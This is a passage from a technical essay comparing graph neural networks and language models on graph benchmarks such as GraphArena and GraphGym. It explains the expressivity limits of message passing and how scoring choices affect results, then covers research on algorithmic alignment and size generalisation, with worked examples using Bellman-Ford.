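| Sum of GIN values after 0, 1 and 2 rounds | 12, 36, 108 | 12, 36, 108 |
| Connected components | 1 | 2 |
| Largest clique | 2 | 3 |
| Largest independent set | 3 | 2 |
| Smallest vertex cover | 3 | 4 |

The GIN values use the simplified version from the earlier five-node example, in which a node's new value is its own plus its neighbours'. Without that simplification, the two graphs' outputs still match for any learned weights, number of rounds and aggregate. This includes GAT's weighted sum, because equal scores produce equal weights. On each of the four tasks, a GNN of this kind must therefore be wrong on at least one of the two graphs. If a test contained equal numbers of rings and triangle pairs, training could not raise the GNN's accuracy above 50%.

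This is a worst case, and most graphs don't have such symmetry. In the five-node example, one round of GIN gave the five nodes four different values, and the only two nodes with the same value, A and B, are interchangeable. GraphArena takes its graphs from real networks, where some people have many more links than others, so the nodes' vectors soon differ. The proof shows that these GNNs cannot be right on every graph, but it does not show how often this limit affects the graphs in the benchmark.

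A GNN can also exactly solve the GraphArena task of counting two nodes' common neighbours. The network gives those two nodes the value 1 and all others 0, then adds up the values of each node's neighbours. In the five-node example with A and B marked, C gets 2, A and B get 1 each, and D and E get 0. In a graph of any size, the nodes with a total of 2 are the common neighbours, and a readout counts them. This one-round network carries out the standard procedure of comparing two neighbour lists, so calling it pattern-fitting would be odd.

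GIN's sum keeps information that an average or a maximum loses, so GIN should beat the other GNNs in both benchmarks if the proved limits largely determined the scores. It did so on GraphArena's polynomial-time tasks, but in GraphGym it had the lowest overall score of the four GNNs, 40.0% against 46.1% to 48.2%. Wang and colleagues tested on graphs far larger than those used in training, which may have hurt GIN's sums in particular, but GIN was also last on the 10-node graphs. The gap there was only three or four tasks out of 70, which is weak evidence that GIN is worse but better evidence that its theoretical advantage had little effect on these tasks.

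### Labels and random numbers

The ring and the triangles give the same output only because all their nodes start alike. Marking one node is enough to separate them. Start node 1 with the value 1 and every other node with 0, and run two rounds in which each node adds its neighbours' values to its own:

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total | Nodes above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
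| Ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Two triangles (1–2–3 and 4–5–6) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

The totals still match, so a plain sum at the end would not show the difference. If a learned layer first turns every positive value into 1, the sums become 5 and 3. In the triangles, the mark can never spread beyond the first three nodes.

The choice of node 1 was arbitrary, and the answer to a question about the whole graph should not depend on it. One remedy is to run the network many times, giving every node a new random starting value each time, and average the outputs. For example, a coin toss could colour each node red or blue, and the network could use two rounds of message passing to count the nodes that have only red nodes within two steps, themselves included. On the ring, five nodes lie within two steps, so the chance that all are red is 1 in 32. On a triangle, there are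 three, so the chance is 1 in 8. Over many runs, the count averages about 0.19 for the ring and 0.75 for the two triangles.

Random starting values can therefore give a GNN abilities it otherwise lacks. Nerem and colleagues cite Loukas's proof that message passing can simulate any distributed computation if each node has a unique label, the functions are suitable, and the network is deep and wide enough. They also build on the fact that random starting values suffice for any one fixed graph size, since numbers drawn from a continuous range almost certainly all differ and so serve as labels.

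Their own result concerns larger graphs, which need more distinct labels, while a fixed network can use only a limited number. The argument covers networks with a stability property, meaning that if every starting value changes by at most $\delta$, the output changes by at most $L\delta$, with the same constant $L$ for graphs of every size. Networks that aggregate with a mean or a maximum and finish by averaging over the nodes have this property.

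Suppose that each node starts with one random number between 0 and 1, and round these numbers to the nearest of $m$ evenly spaced values. No number moves by more than $1/(2m)$, so the average output changes by at most

$$\frac{L}{2m}$$

whatever the size of the graph. With $L = 1$ and 50 values, the change is at most 0.01. The network could therefore do almost equally well with 50 colours. In a ten-node graph, most nodes would have a colour to themselves. In a graph of 10,000 nodes, about 200 nodes would share each one.

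Nerem and colleagues then use the ring and the two triangles to build graphs on which repeated colours can cause failure. They connect many copies of this pair so that failing to distinguish the ring from the triangles in even one copy hides the difference between the two large graphs. With two colours, all six nodes of a ring get the same colour with probability 1/32, as do all six nodes of the two triangles. Both happen in a given copy with probability 1/1,024, and the colours then don't help in that copy. A random colouring avoids this in every copy about 37% of the time when there are 1,024 copies, but only about once in 22,000 attempts when there are 10,240. For a fixed number of colours, the number of runs required grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

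The result covers GIN's plain sums only if there is a limit on how many neighbours a node can have. It also concerns graphs built to be difficult, and gives no reason to expect trouble at GraphArena's 50 nodes. For the "pattern" argument, this means that the inability to count triangles is specific to GNNs whose nodes all start with the same features. Random labels remove that limit at any one graph size, but cannot be relied on at every size.

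### Information moves one edge per round

The second limit is the reach of message passing, and giving every node a unique label would not remove it. GraphGym's GNNs use two rounds, so nothing three or more edges away affects a node's vector.

GraphGym's tasks include finding the shortest path from a source node to a target node. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues run the two rounds, add up all the node vectors, and attach the source's and target's own vectors before the final layer. In the six-node ring, where all nodes start alike, the source could be node 1 and the target node 2, 3 or 4, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. All six node vectors are equal, so the final layer receives the same input in all three cases and must give the same answer.

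Marking the source and target before the first round would help. The vector of a node within two steps of both could then depend on both marks, so a two-round network could recognise distances of up to four. At a distance of five or more, no node's vector depends on both marks, and the network can only estimate the distance from other properties, such as the graph's number of nodes and edges.

The diameter, the longest shortest path in a graph, is harder because the input doesn't identify the two nodes that are furthest apart. For example, two graphs might each have a central node with three chains attached. If the chains have 10 nodes each, the diameter is 20 edges, from the tip of one chain to the tip of another. If they have 20, 5 and 5 nodes, the diameter is 25. Both graphs have 31 nodes, within the range of 10 to 50 that GraphGym used for training.

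After two rounds, a node's vector can reflect the centre or the tip of its arm only if that point is at most two steps away. Even on an arm of five nodes, no node is that close to both. Both graphs therefore have one centre, three tips, the same numbers of nodes one and two steps from the centre or a tip, and 15 nodes in between with identical surroundings. The two sets of node vectors are identical, so the outputs are too. A third round would distinguish the two graphs, because the second node on a five-node arm is two steps from the centre and three from the tip. But three rounds would fail in the same way on a similar pair whose arms all had at least seven nodes.

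Unlike the earlier limit, this one can be overcome with more rounds, at least up to a known graph size. A deep enough GNN can distinguish the two graphs with arms, whereas a GNN whose nodes start alike cannot distinguish the ring from the triangles at any depth.

Width also matters. GraphGym's GNNs have 16 numbers per node, which hold 512 bits if they are ordinary 32-bit numbers. A unique label in a graph of 10,000 nodes takes 14 bits, so a node's vector could store at most 36 labels. Trained networks pack information much less tightly than this, and even 36 labels are far too few to record the surroundings of a node with hundreds of neighbours.

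GraphGym's results are a poor test of whether GNNs in general can solve graph problems, because two rounds of message passing rule out an exact answer on many of its shortest-path and diameter questions. It is less clear whether the same is true of GraphArena, which does not report the depth or width of its GNNs. The graphs in its diameter problems average only 13 nodes and 22 edges, so distances are short and a few rounds would cover much of each graph.

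### Predicting a number and naming the nodes

Tang and colleagues set up the GNNs in GraphArena to output only a number, so the networks could only do regression. Their behaving like regression models is therefore not a discovery about GNNs. Wang and colleagues made the same choice more explicitly in GraphGym. They trained each network to minimise the squared error of one output and rounded it to the nearest whole number, even for yes/no questions.

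The choice also changes what counts as correct. A GNN that output 4 would have been marked correct on the graph for which Llama3-8b listed four authors who do not form a clique.

The two kinds of model therefore took different tests, and the difference favours the GNNs. The scores probably understate Claude's lead on all the polynomial-time problems and the small NP-complete ones, and overstate GIN's lead where it has one. GraphArena's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much GIN's lead is overstated.

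On the large NP-complete problems, Claude gave the best answer 7.2% of the time and an answer that broke the rules 47.0% of the time. Marking by number alone could raise the score only for the rule-breaking answers, because a valid but inferior answer has the wrong number by definition. To reach GIN's 25.8%, about 40% of the rule-breaking answers would need to have the right number by coincidence. That is possible for clique sizes, which vary little, but much less likely for the travelling salesman problem, where the number is a distance in kilometres. Tang and colleagues recorded every response, so rescoring them by number would show how much of the reversal comes from the marking. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that the marking accounts for part of the reversal and perhaps not all of it.

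The GNNs are also at a disadvantage on the travelling salesman problem. In one of GraphArena's example prompts, the shortest route through four airports is 37,125 kilometres long. A network that predicted 37,000 would be wrong unless the scoring allowed some tolerance. If GIN scored about zero on this task, it must have averaged about 31% on the other five large NP-complete tasks.

A GNN can output a full solution, but the design depends on the task:

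| Tasks | What the GNNs predicted | What a full solution needs |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | How many there are | A yes or no for each node |
| Maximum clique, maximum independent set, minimum vertex cover | The size of the set | A yes or no for each node, with choices that fit together |
| Shortest distance, diameter | The number of edges | The nodes of one path, in order |
| Connected components | How many there are | Exactly one node from each piece |
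| Maximum common subgraph, graph edit distance | The shared size or the number of edits | A matching between the nodes of two graphs |
| Travelling salesman | The length of the route | An order for all the airports |

Symmetry is a problem here too. A largest independent set of the six-node ring consists of every second node. If the nodes start with the same features, the network gives all six the same output, so it must mark all of them or none. To mark every second node, it needs labels, random numbers or a separate step that selects nodes one at a time. It needs the same help to pick exactly one node from each triangle in the components task.

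This gives Tang and colleagues a good reply, because designing a GNN for each task takes real effort. A language model handles all ten tasks with the same weights, given a description and one solved example. GraphGym shows this effort on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained 280 separate networks, one for each combination of four designs and 70 tasks, and left out the other 132 tasks because their answers, such as lists, paths and sets, could not be expressed as a single number.

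But a model's convenience is separate from whether it solves the problem. A pocket calculator cannot take a question in English, but it still computes the sum. The effort of designing GNNs is a strong reason to prefer a language model for a new or occasional problem, but it is not evidence that a GNN's correct answers come from superficial patterns.

### The score for always giving the commonest answer

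A program that ignores the graph and always outputs the most common answer in the training data would be a useful baseline for testing the pattern claim directly. Neither GraphArena's paper nor GraphGym's comparison of GNNs with language models reports the accuracy of such a program.

An invented example shows why it matters. Suppose that a test has 100 graphs of similar size, which we divide into three groups by their number of edges, and that the largest cliques are distributed like this:

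| Largest clique | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few edges | 8 | 15 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Medium | 0 | 8 | 23 | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| Many edges | 0 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 9 | 30 |
| **All** | 8 | 23 | 38 | 22 | 9 | 100 |

A program that always outputs 4 is right on 38 graphs. One that counts the edges and outputs 3, 4 or 5 for the three groups is right on 15 + 23 + 13 = 51. Neither program looks for a clique. A GNN that scored 38% on this test would have learned nothing useful, and one that scored 51% would have learned no more than the edge count, which it can compute with a single round and a sum. Only a score well above 51% would suggest that the network had learned something about how the edges fit together.

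On GraphArena's small NP-complete tasks, GIN averaged 33.8%, GraphSAGE 33.7% and GAT 32.3%. Without the distribution of answers for each task, we can't tell whether these scores are well above the baseline or roughly equal to it. The three designs use different aggregates, but they would score about the same if they all relied on the same simple properties, such as the number of nodes and edges, so the closeness of their scores mildly supports Tang and colleagues. On the large NP-complete problems, GIN is about eight points ahead of the other two, which is harder to explain by a baseline that all three could reach.

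The baseline in GraphGym may be high because some of the 70 tasks have yes/no answers, and always giving the more common of two answers is right at least half the time. As a hypothetical example, if half the tasks were yes/no questions and half asked for numbers, and the most common answer was right for 65% of the yes/no questions and 25% of the others, the baseline would be 45%, close to the GNNs' average of 45.5%.

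However, a network can also do worse than this baseline because of how it was trained. Training on squared error pushes outputs towards the average answer, which may never be correct. Suppose 60% of graphs with certain properties have the answer 2 and 40% have the answer 7. The output that minimises squared error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4, which is always wrong, while always answering 2 would score 60%. A network trained to choose among whole-number answers would avoid this problem, so GraphGym's method may hide some of what its GNNs learned.

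A low or moderate score under this method is weak evidence of how much a GNN learned. The baseline would make either score easier to interpret, and it takes very little computation.

### Language models and patterns

The claim that language models solve the problems also needs testing. The best evidence for it is that a model is unlikely to list the right nodes by accident, but a correct list need not come from a correct procedure. In a graph with about half of all possible edges, a model could sometimes be right by listing the names that occur most often in the prompt. In the five-node example, C occurs most often, and A, B and D tie for second. Choosing C and two of those three at random would find the triangle one time in three.

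Some results already discussed are hard to reconcile with the view that language models follow a reliable procedure. An algorithm gives the same answer however the edges are written down, yet the format and order of the text change language models' accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 also did much better on independent sets than on vertex covers, although a solution to either problem immediately gives a solution to the other.

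GraphGym's single-problem tasks include both classical problems and problems from LeetCode. Classical problems such as shortest path appear in many textbooks and tutorials. LeetCode problems often add unusual conditions to classical ones. In text mode, 15 language models averaged 39.2% on the classical tasks and 22.0% on the LeetCode tasks, and every model did worse on the latter. Even on ten-node graphs, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, fell from 98.6% to 72.5%.

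Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores on classical problems may partly reflect the models' training data. The gap could also arise because the LeetCode problems are harder, although the researchers tried to balance the two groups for complexity. Because a program generates the graphs, 72.5% on the less familiar problems is far more than a model could get by repeating memorised answers. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have learned procedures that it can apply to new graphs, but it seems to apply them less reliably when the problem is in a less familiar form.

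Training a language model on graph problems can produce something closer to pattern-fitting. GraphWiz is Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, further trained on 17,158 questions about nine classical graph tasks. It scored between 0.2% and 1.2% on GraphArena's small problems, which Tang and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in the tasks and in how the graphs are written down. In GraphGym, it reached 7.2% on classical tasks and 0.6% on LeetCode ones. Some of its gain over the original Llama-2-7B came from writing answers in a form the scoring program could read.

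Both GNNs and language models range from exact procedures to rough associations, depending on the task, the design and the training. A one-round GNN can compute common neighbours exactly at any size, while a language model can follow a search correctly on ten nodes and then skip an edge on thirty. A sharper test than overall accuracy would use pairs of graphs with the same number of nodes, number of edges and degrees but different answers, such as the ring and the two triangles. A GNN or language model that relies only on these counts would get at least one graph in each pair wrong.

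### The GNNs' drop on larger graphs

All three GNNs were less accurate on GraphArena's large graphs than on its small ones. The way the researchers made the training data suggests that this was not a failure of size generalisation, in which patterns learned from small graphs stop working on larger ones.

Tang and colleagues generated the training and test problems with the same procedure, which produces equal numbers of small and large graphs for every task. The paper does not list the sizes of the training graphs, but half of them were probably in the larger range, which would mean that the networks were tested only on sizes they had trained on.

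Under that reading, several ordinary causes could explain the drop. One is that larger graphs have larger answers, which are harder to match exactly. Suppose a network's predictions are typically 10% too high. When the right answer is 3, the network outputs 3.3, which rounds to 3 and is correct. When the right answer is 12, it outputs 13.2, which rounds to 13 and is wrong. The relative error is the same on both graphs, but accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

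Larger graphs also tend to have a wider spread of possible answers, so the most common one is right less often. A network that had learned only the most common answer for each size would lose accuracy too. If the number of rounds is small, larger graphs also contain more pairs of nodes too far apart for any node's vector to reflect both. All of these causes can lower accuracy even on graph sizes that were in the training data.

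The drop does show that these three designs, with this amount of training, did not learn procedures that work equally well across GraphArena's range of graph sizes. A network that had learned to compare neighbour lists would not lose accuracy at 50 nodes. But the drop does not show how the networks would perform at 51 nodes or 500, and GIN keeping 76% of its NP-complete accuracy is not evidence that it would keep any beyond 30 nodes.

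Measuring size generalisation would require training one network on only the small graphs and another of the same design on the large graphs, then testing both on new large graphs. If the first did much worse than the second, unfamiliar size would be the cause, but if both did badly, the larger problems would be harder for that design. Comparing both with a baseline that always gives the most common answer at the larger size would show whether either had learned anything. GraphGym comes closer to such a test, since its GNNs were trained on graphs of at most 50 nodes and then run on graphs of up to 10,000.

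## The view that a graph neural network shaped like the algorithm carries over to larger graphs

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains neural networks to carry out known algorithms, would expect standard designs like GraphGym's to struggle on graphs far larger than those in training. They think a GNN can carry over to much larger graphs if each layer does the same kind of work as one step of an algorithm for the problem. Breadth-first search, for example, works on graphs of any size because every step applies the same small rule to a node and its neighbours. A network that has learned the rule should also work at any size.

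*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019), an early test of this idea, trained GNNs on the individual steps of classical algorithms instead of only on the final answers. The training graphs had just 20 nodes. The paper compares this to how people work out an algorithm on graphs small enough to check by hand and expect it to be right on large ones. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) extended the approach to 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. It excludes NP-hard problems so that correct answers can be generated reliably for large inputs. Most of the evidence for this view also comes from polynomial-time tasks.

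### One step of Bellman-Ford as one layer

Algorithmic alignment is a match between a network's computation steps and those of the algorithm it is to learn. The usual example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from one source node to every other node when the edges have weights. It keeps a current best distance $d_v$ for each node $v$ and applies the same update over and over:

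$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$. Each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0, so it can keep its current value. The source starts at 0, and every other node starts at a number larger than any distance in the graph.

A message-passing layer can have almost the same form:

$$h_v' = f_{\text{up}}\Big(\min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}(h_u, w_{uv}),\; h_v\Big)$$

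The functions $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$ are small neural networks. If $f_{\text{agg}}$ learns to add its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ learns to output the minimum, the layer performs exactly one Bellman-Ford step.

Take a graph with a source S, three other nodes A, B and C, and four edges: S–A with weight 1, S–B with weight 4, A–B with weight 2 and B–C with weight 1. Every node except S starts at 10. The distances then change as follows:

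| Round | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The network can reach the same numbers by a different route. Suppose that training has produced an $f_{\text{agg}}$ that adds its inputs and doubles the result, and an $f_{\text{up}}$ that halves the minimum. This is what node B receives in round 2:

| From | Bellman-Ford | Network |
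|---|---|---|
| B itself | 4 + 0 = 4 | 8 |
| S | 0 + 4 = 4 | 8 |
| A | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 |
| C | 10 + 1 = 11 | 22 |
| Result | 3 | 6, halved to 3 |

C gets its correct distance only in the third round because its shortest path from S has three edges. Since the number of rounds must grow with the length of the paths, designs in this field apply the same layer repeatedly instead of using a fixed stack of layers. Veličković and colleagues also trained a small component that estimates after each round whether to stop.

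Repeating a layer also repeats its errors. If a trained layer always outputs 1.02 times the correct minimum, then on a chain of edges with weight 1, the node three edges from the source gets 3.12 instead of 3, which still rounds to the right answer. The node 100 edges away gets about 318 instead of 100. An error too small to notice on 20-node graphs can therefore make the answer wrong on a graph with long paths.

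### Sums and averages when nodes have more neighbours

If the layer adds up its inputs, as GIN does, B receives 4 + 4 + 3 + 11 = 22 in round 2. If B had one more neighbour, with distance 9 and an edge of weight 3 to B, the minimum would still be 3 but the sum would be 34. The sum depends on how many neighbours B has, which is irrelevant to the shortest distance.

A network can still get an approximate minimum out of a sum if it first transforms each incoming value $x_u$ and then reverses the transformation:

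$$\min_u x_u \approx -\frac{1}{t}\ln \sum_u e^{-t x_u}$$

The approximation gets worse as neighbours are added. With $t = 5$, the result is 0.14 too low if two neighbours tie for the smallest value and 1.06 too low if 200 tie. When edges have weight 1, the second error is larger than the weight of an edge. The network would also have to learn the exponential and the logarithm from examples.

GAT has a similar problem. Suppose its score for each incoming value is −2 times that value, so small values get most of the weight. If one neighbour sends 3 and another sends 4, the weighted average is 3.12. If one sends 3 and 200 send 4, the average is 3.96, and the shortest route barely affects the result.

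Veličković and colleagues' experiment matches this reasoning. They trained on seven types of graph, including grids, trees and random graphs, with 100 training graphs of each type. For every node, the network had to name the neighbour through which the shortest path arrives. The minimum in their design is a maximum, which does the same job once the network flips the signs. These are the percentages of correct answers after the last step:

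| How the layer combines neighbours | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.8 | 93.9 | 88.8 |
| Mean | 93.2 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Sum | 80.5 | 52.1 | 37.3 |
| GAT (best version) | 60.4 | 49.7 | 44.9 |

The mean is less than four points behind the maximum at 20 nodes, the size used in training, but 45 points behind at 100 nodes. Testing only at the training size would have made the two designs look nearly equivalent. With the sum, distance estimates at 100 nodes grew so large that the average error was infinite.

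The aligned network's accuracy kept falling as graphs grew, to 72.7% at 1,000 nodes and 67.7% at 1,500, so it had learned only an approximation of the algorithm. When Veličković and colleagues trained on 100-node graphs instead, accuracy at 1,000 nodes was 96.3%. Training on the algorithm's steps also helped, since a copy of the network trained only on final answers scored 78.8% at 100 nodes, ten points lower. Each test size had only five graphs per type, so small differences mean little, but most of these are large.

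Sums work well for algorithms that suit them, such as finding which nodes are reachable from a source. A network can give reached nodes the value 1 and others 0, then mark a node as reached if the sum $s$ over itself and its neighbours is at least 1. The ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, computes this exactly as $s - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$, however many neighbours there are. In the same experiment, the sum was 98.6% accurate on reachability at 100 nodes, and GAT was almost perfect. The mean scored 21.4%, which Veličković and colleagues attribute to the network using most of its capacity for the shortest-path task it was learning at the same time.

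### Straight lines outside the training range

A neural network can learn almost any function within the range of its training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how the small networks inside a GNN behave on inputs outside that range, to explain why a sum-based GNN still can't learn whatever Bellman-Ford needs.

Most of these networks use ReLU, so their output is made of straight pieces joined at bends. Training places the bends where the data are, and beyond the last bend the output continues in a straight line. For example, a network trained on the squares of numbers from 0 to 10 might fit them almost perfectly, with a slope near 20 at the end. Given an input of 20, it would output roughly 300 instead of 400.

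Xu and colleagues proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. Under the same assumptions, they proved that the network can learn a linear function correctly everywhere if the training data cover every direction. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs became almost perfectly linear soon after the inputs left the training range.

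This led them to a stricter form of alignment. A network's learned parts need only match easily learned functions to do well inside the training range, but they must match linear ones to do well outside it, so any nonlinear step has to be built into the design. Bellman-Ford can be split this way because $d_u + w_{uv}$ is linear and the layer itself can take the minimum. If the layer took a sum instead, the learned parts would have to imitate an exponential and a logarithm to reproduce the minimum, and they would become linear as soon as distances or numbers of neighbours exceeded those in training.

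They tested the idea on finding the highest degree in a graph, which needs only one round. A GNN that took a maximum over the nodes did well on unfamiliar graphs, but one that took a sum did not. They also proved, again in the idealised case, that training the maximum version finds the right function if the training graphs vary enough in their highest and lowest degrees. Rings don't satisfy this condition, because every node in every ring has degree 2. Training data also mattered in the shortest-path experiments, where GNNs that took a minimum did better than ones that used sums but still made larger errors on new graphs when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense.

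### Proofs that small graphs can be enough

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved that suitable training on a few small graphs forces a network to carry out Bellman-Ford on graphs of every size. A simplified network with only five learned numbers makes the reasoning easy to follow. Leaving out ReLU, its layer is

$$h_v' = w_2 \min_{u \in N(v)}\big(W_{11}\, h_u + W_{12}\, w_{uv} + b_1\big) + b_2$$

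The first kind of training graph is a single edge of weight $a$ leading away from the source. The far node should get the value $a$, and the network outputs $w_2 W_{12}\, a + (w_2 b_1 + b_2)$. If this output is correct for two different values of $a$, then $w_2 W_{12} = 1$ and $w_2 b_1 + b_2 = 0$. The second kind is a path of two edges whose middle node already has the distance $a$ and whose second edge has weight 0. The last node should also get $a$, which forces $w_2 W_{11} = 1$. When these three equations hold, the layer computes the Bellman-Ford update. The earlier network that doubled and then halved satisfies them, since 2 × ½ = 1.

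The actual proof uses eight such paths, because ReLU can make the output flat for some inputs and the extra paths rule that out. It also covers imperfect training. If every output on the eight paths is within $\varepsilon/20$ of the right value, then the error of one step on any graph is at most $\varepsilon$ times the right value, plus $\varepsilon$.

A realistic network has thousands of weights, and a few small graphs cannot determine them all. Nerem and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each non-zero weight. They showed that Bellman-Ford can be written with the fewest non-zero weights a network needs to fit their training graphs. That minimum is 10 for two steps of the algorithm in a network with two message-passing layers and two-layer networks inside them. A network whose loss is close enough to the lowest possible must have this sparse form, and an argument like the one above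 then determines the remaining weights.

The guarantee applies only if the layer takes a minimum, the edge weights are not negative, the input marks the source, and the training set contains particular path graphs. Above all, training must get close to the lowest possible loss. That loss includes a count of non-zero weights, which gradient descent cannot directly minimise, so in the experiments Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with the sum of the weights' absolute values, a common substitute.

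They trained a network on two Bellman-Ford steps and tested it on random graphs with an average of five neighbours per node. They then ran the same network three times in a row, to compute six steps. These are the average relative errors:

| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, with penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.36% | 6.2% | 0.22% |
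| 500 | 2.4% | 0.36% | 8.8% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.35% | 9.5% | 0.41% |

The number of nodes makes little difference to the two-step errors, with or without the penalty. When the network runs three times, the errors grow three- to fivefold without the penalty but stay below half a percent with it. On a separate set of small rings, complete graphs and dense random graphs, the error was 0.6% with the penalty and 28.8% without it, so taking a minimum in the layer was not enough by itself.

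Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extended this kind of guarantee to other algorithms. Their approach treats learning as a problem of coverage. Suppose that there is a way to measure how different two inputs are, and that a finite set of training inputs comes within a small distance of every possible input, including graphs of any size. Suppose also that the trained network $f$ and the algorithm $f^*$ both change only gradually as the input changes. For any input $x$, let $x_i$ be the nearest training input. Then

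$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

The middle term is the training error. The other two are small because $x$ and $x_i$ are close, and a penalty during training keeps the network's output from changing too quickly between them. All three terms are therefore small on graphs of every size.

The argument works for layers that take a minimum, a maximum, a mean or a suitably scaled sum, but not for plain sums when nodes can have any number of neighbours. A plain sum can compute a node's degree, and the nodes of the complete graphs with 2, 3, 4 and more nodes have degrees 1, 2, 3 and so on. For degree to change only gradually with the input, these graphs must all lie at least some fixed distance apart, so no finite training set can come close to all of them.

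| Task | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|
| Distances along paths of at most K edges from a marked source | Yes, with a minimum |
| PageRank, which scores nodes by the links they receive | Yes, with a mean |
| Choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag, when the number of items is limited | Yes, with a minimum, for bags of any capacity |
| Distances when the input does not mark the source | No, standard GNNs cannot represent them |
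| Total weight of the cheapest set of edges that connects all nodes | Only with a more powerful kind of GNN |
| A node's degree, with no limit on degrees | Not covered, although a plain sum computes it |
| NP-hard problems in general | Outside the analysis |

Whether a fixed number of rounds is enough for larger graphs depends on the task. For PageRank, the error after K rounds is at most $\xi^K$, where $\xi$ is the damping factor. At the common value of 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size. For shortest distances, no fixed number of rounds is enough for every graph, because longer paths need more rounds.

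For Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues reduced the training set to K + 1 paths and replaced the count of non-zero weights with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise. They trained two- and three-layer networks to compute two and three steps and tested them on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes. The test error was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. The error was above 0.8 at both sizes when the input did not mark the source.

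These tests are good evidence that a network can learn the update rule and apply it in large graphs. They are weaker evidence about long paths, because no test went beyond six steps. A 32 by 32 grid also has 1,024 nodes, but its opposite corners are 62 edges apart. Training one network to compute 62 steps directly would be difficult with this method, because the edge weights in the training paths and the strength of the penalty both grow exponentially with K. A two-step network could be run 31 times instead, but its errors could build up with each run. Neither proof guarantees that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss, though it did in these experiments.

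### Larger graphs whose nodes look different

Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, studied GNNs trained without a carefully chosen training set. They found that these networks can fail on larger graphs even at counting edges, though a one-layer GNN can count them correctly at every size by summing the node degrees and halving the total.

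A small example shows how training can miss this solution. Suppose a network gives each node the value $p + q \times \text{degree}$ and adds up the values. The correct setting for counting edges is $p = 0$ and $q = \tfrac12$. If all the training graphs are rings, every degree is 2 and the number of edges equals the number of nodes, so any setting with $p + 2q = 1$ fits perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero stops at $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.4$. On a complete graph of ten nodes, which has 45 edges, that network outputs 38. Other starting points lead to other settings, and a random start has virtually no chance of reaching the correct one. Yehudai and colleagues proved a general version of this for training sets that lack diversity.

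They also proved that the usual penalties on large weights do not in general lead to the right solution. This is consistent with the Bellman-Ford proof, where the penalty works because the researchers chose training graphs on which the sparsest network that fits is the correct algorithm. In the ring example, penalising the sum of absolute weights would happen to favour the right setting, while penalising the sum of squared weights would favour the wrong one.

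Yehudai and colleagues' main result concerns a node's d-pattern, the information about its surroundings that a GNN can use after d rounds. For a node that starts with no properties of its own, this is its degree after one round, its degree and its neighbours' degrees after two, and so on. If every large graph contains a node with a pattern that never occurs in the small ones, there is a network that is perfect on the small graphs, and so can't be distinguished from a correct one using the training data, but is arbitrarily wrong on the large graphs.

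This proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test that, they labelled random graphs with the outputs of a fixed GNN and trained a second GNN to match them, which ensured that a solution for all sizes existed. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and a 30% chance of an edge between each pair, so the average degree was about 12 to 15. When the chance stayed at 30%, the average degree grew with the graph, reaching about 45 at 150 nodes, and the second network's error rose steadily. When they lowered the chance to keep the average degree constant, the network did much better on the larger graphs. On 100-node test graphs, the error was lowest when the chance was 15%, which gives an average degree of about 15, as in training. They found the same pattern with GIN, and on tasks that included finding the size of the largest clique.

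Results on real data are more mixed. On seven collections of molecules, proteins and social networks, Yehudai and colleagues trained on the smaller half of the graphs and tested on the largest tenth. Average accuracy fell from 70.0% on small graphs to 63.5% on large ones. It fell by between 7 and 16 points on five collections and did not fall on the other two. Pre-training the network to describe the patterns around nodes in the large graphs, without giving it the correct answers for those graphs, raised average accuracy on large graphs to 67.5%.

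Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025), in *GraphUniverse*, tested whether the difficulty depends on the task. They generated graphs made of communities, which are groups of nodes with similar features and patterns of links. They trained networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700 nodes. The two tasks were to identify each node's community and to count the triangles in the whole graph.

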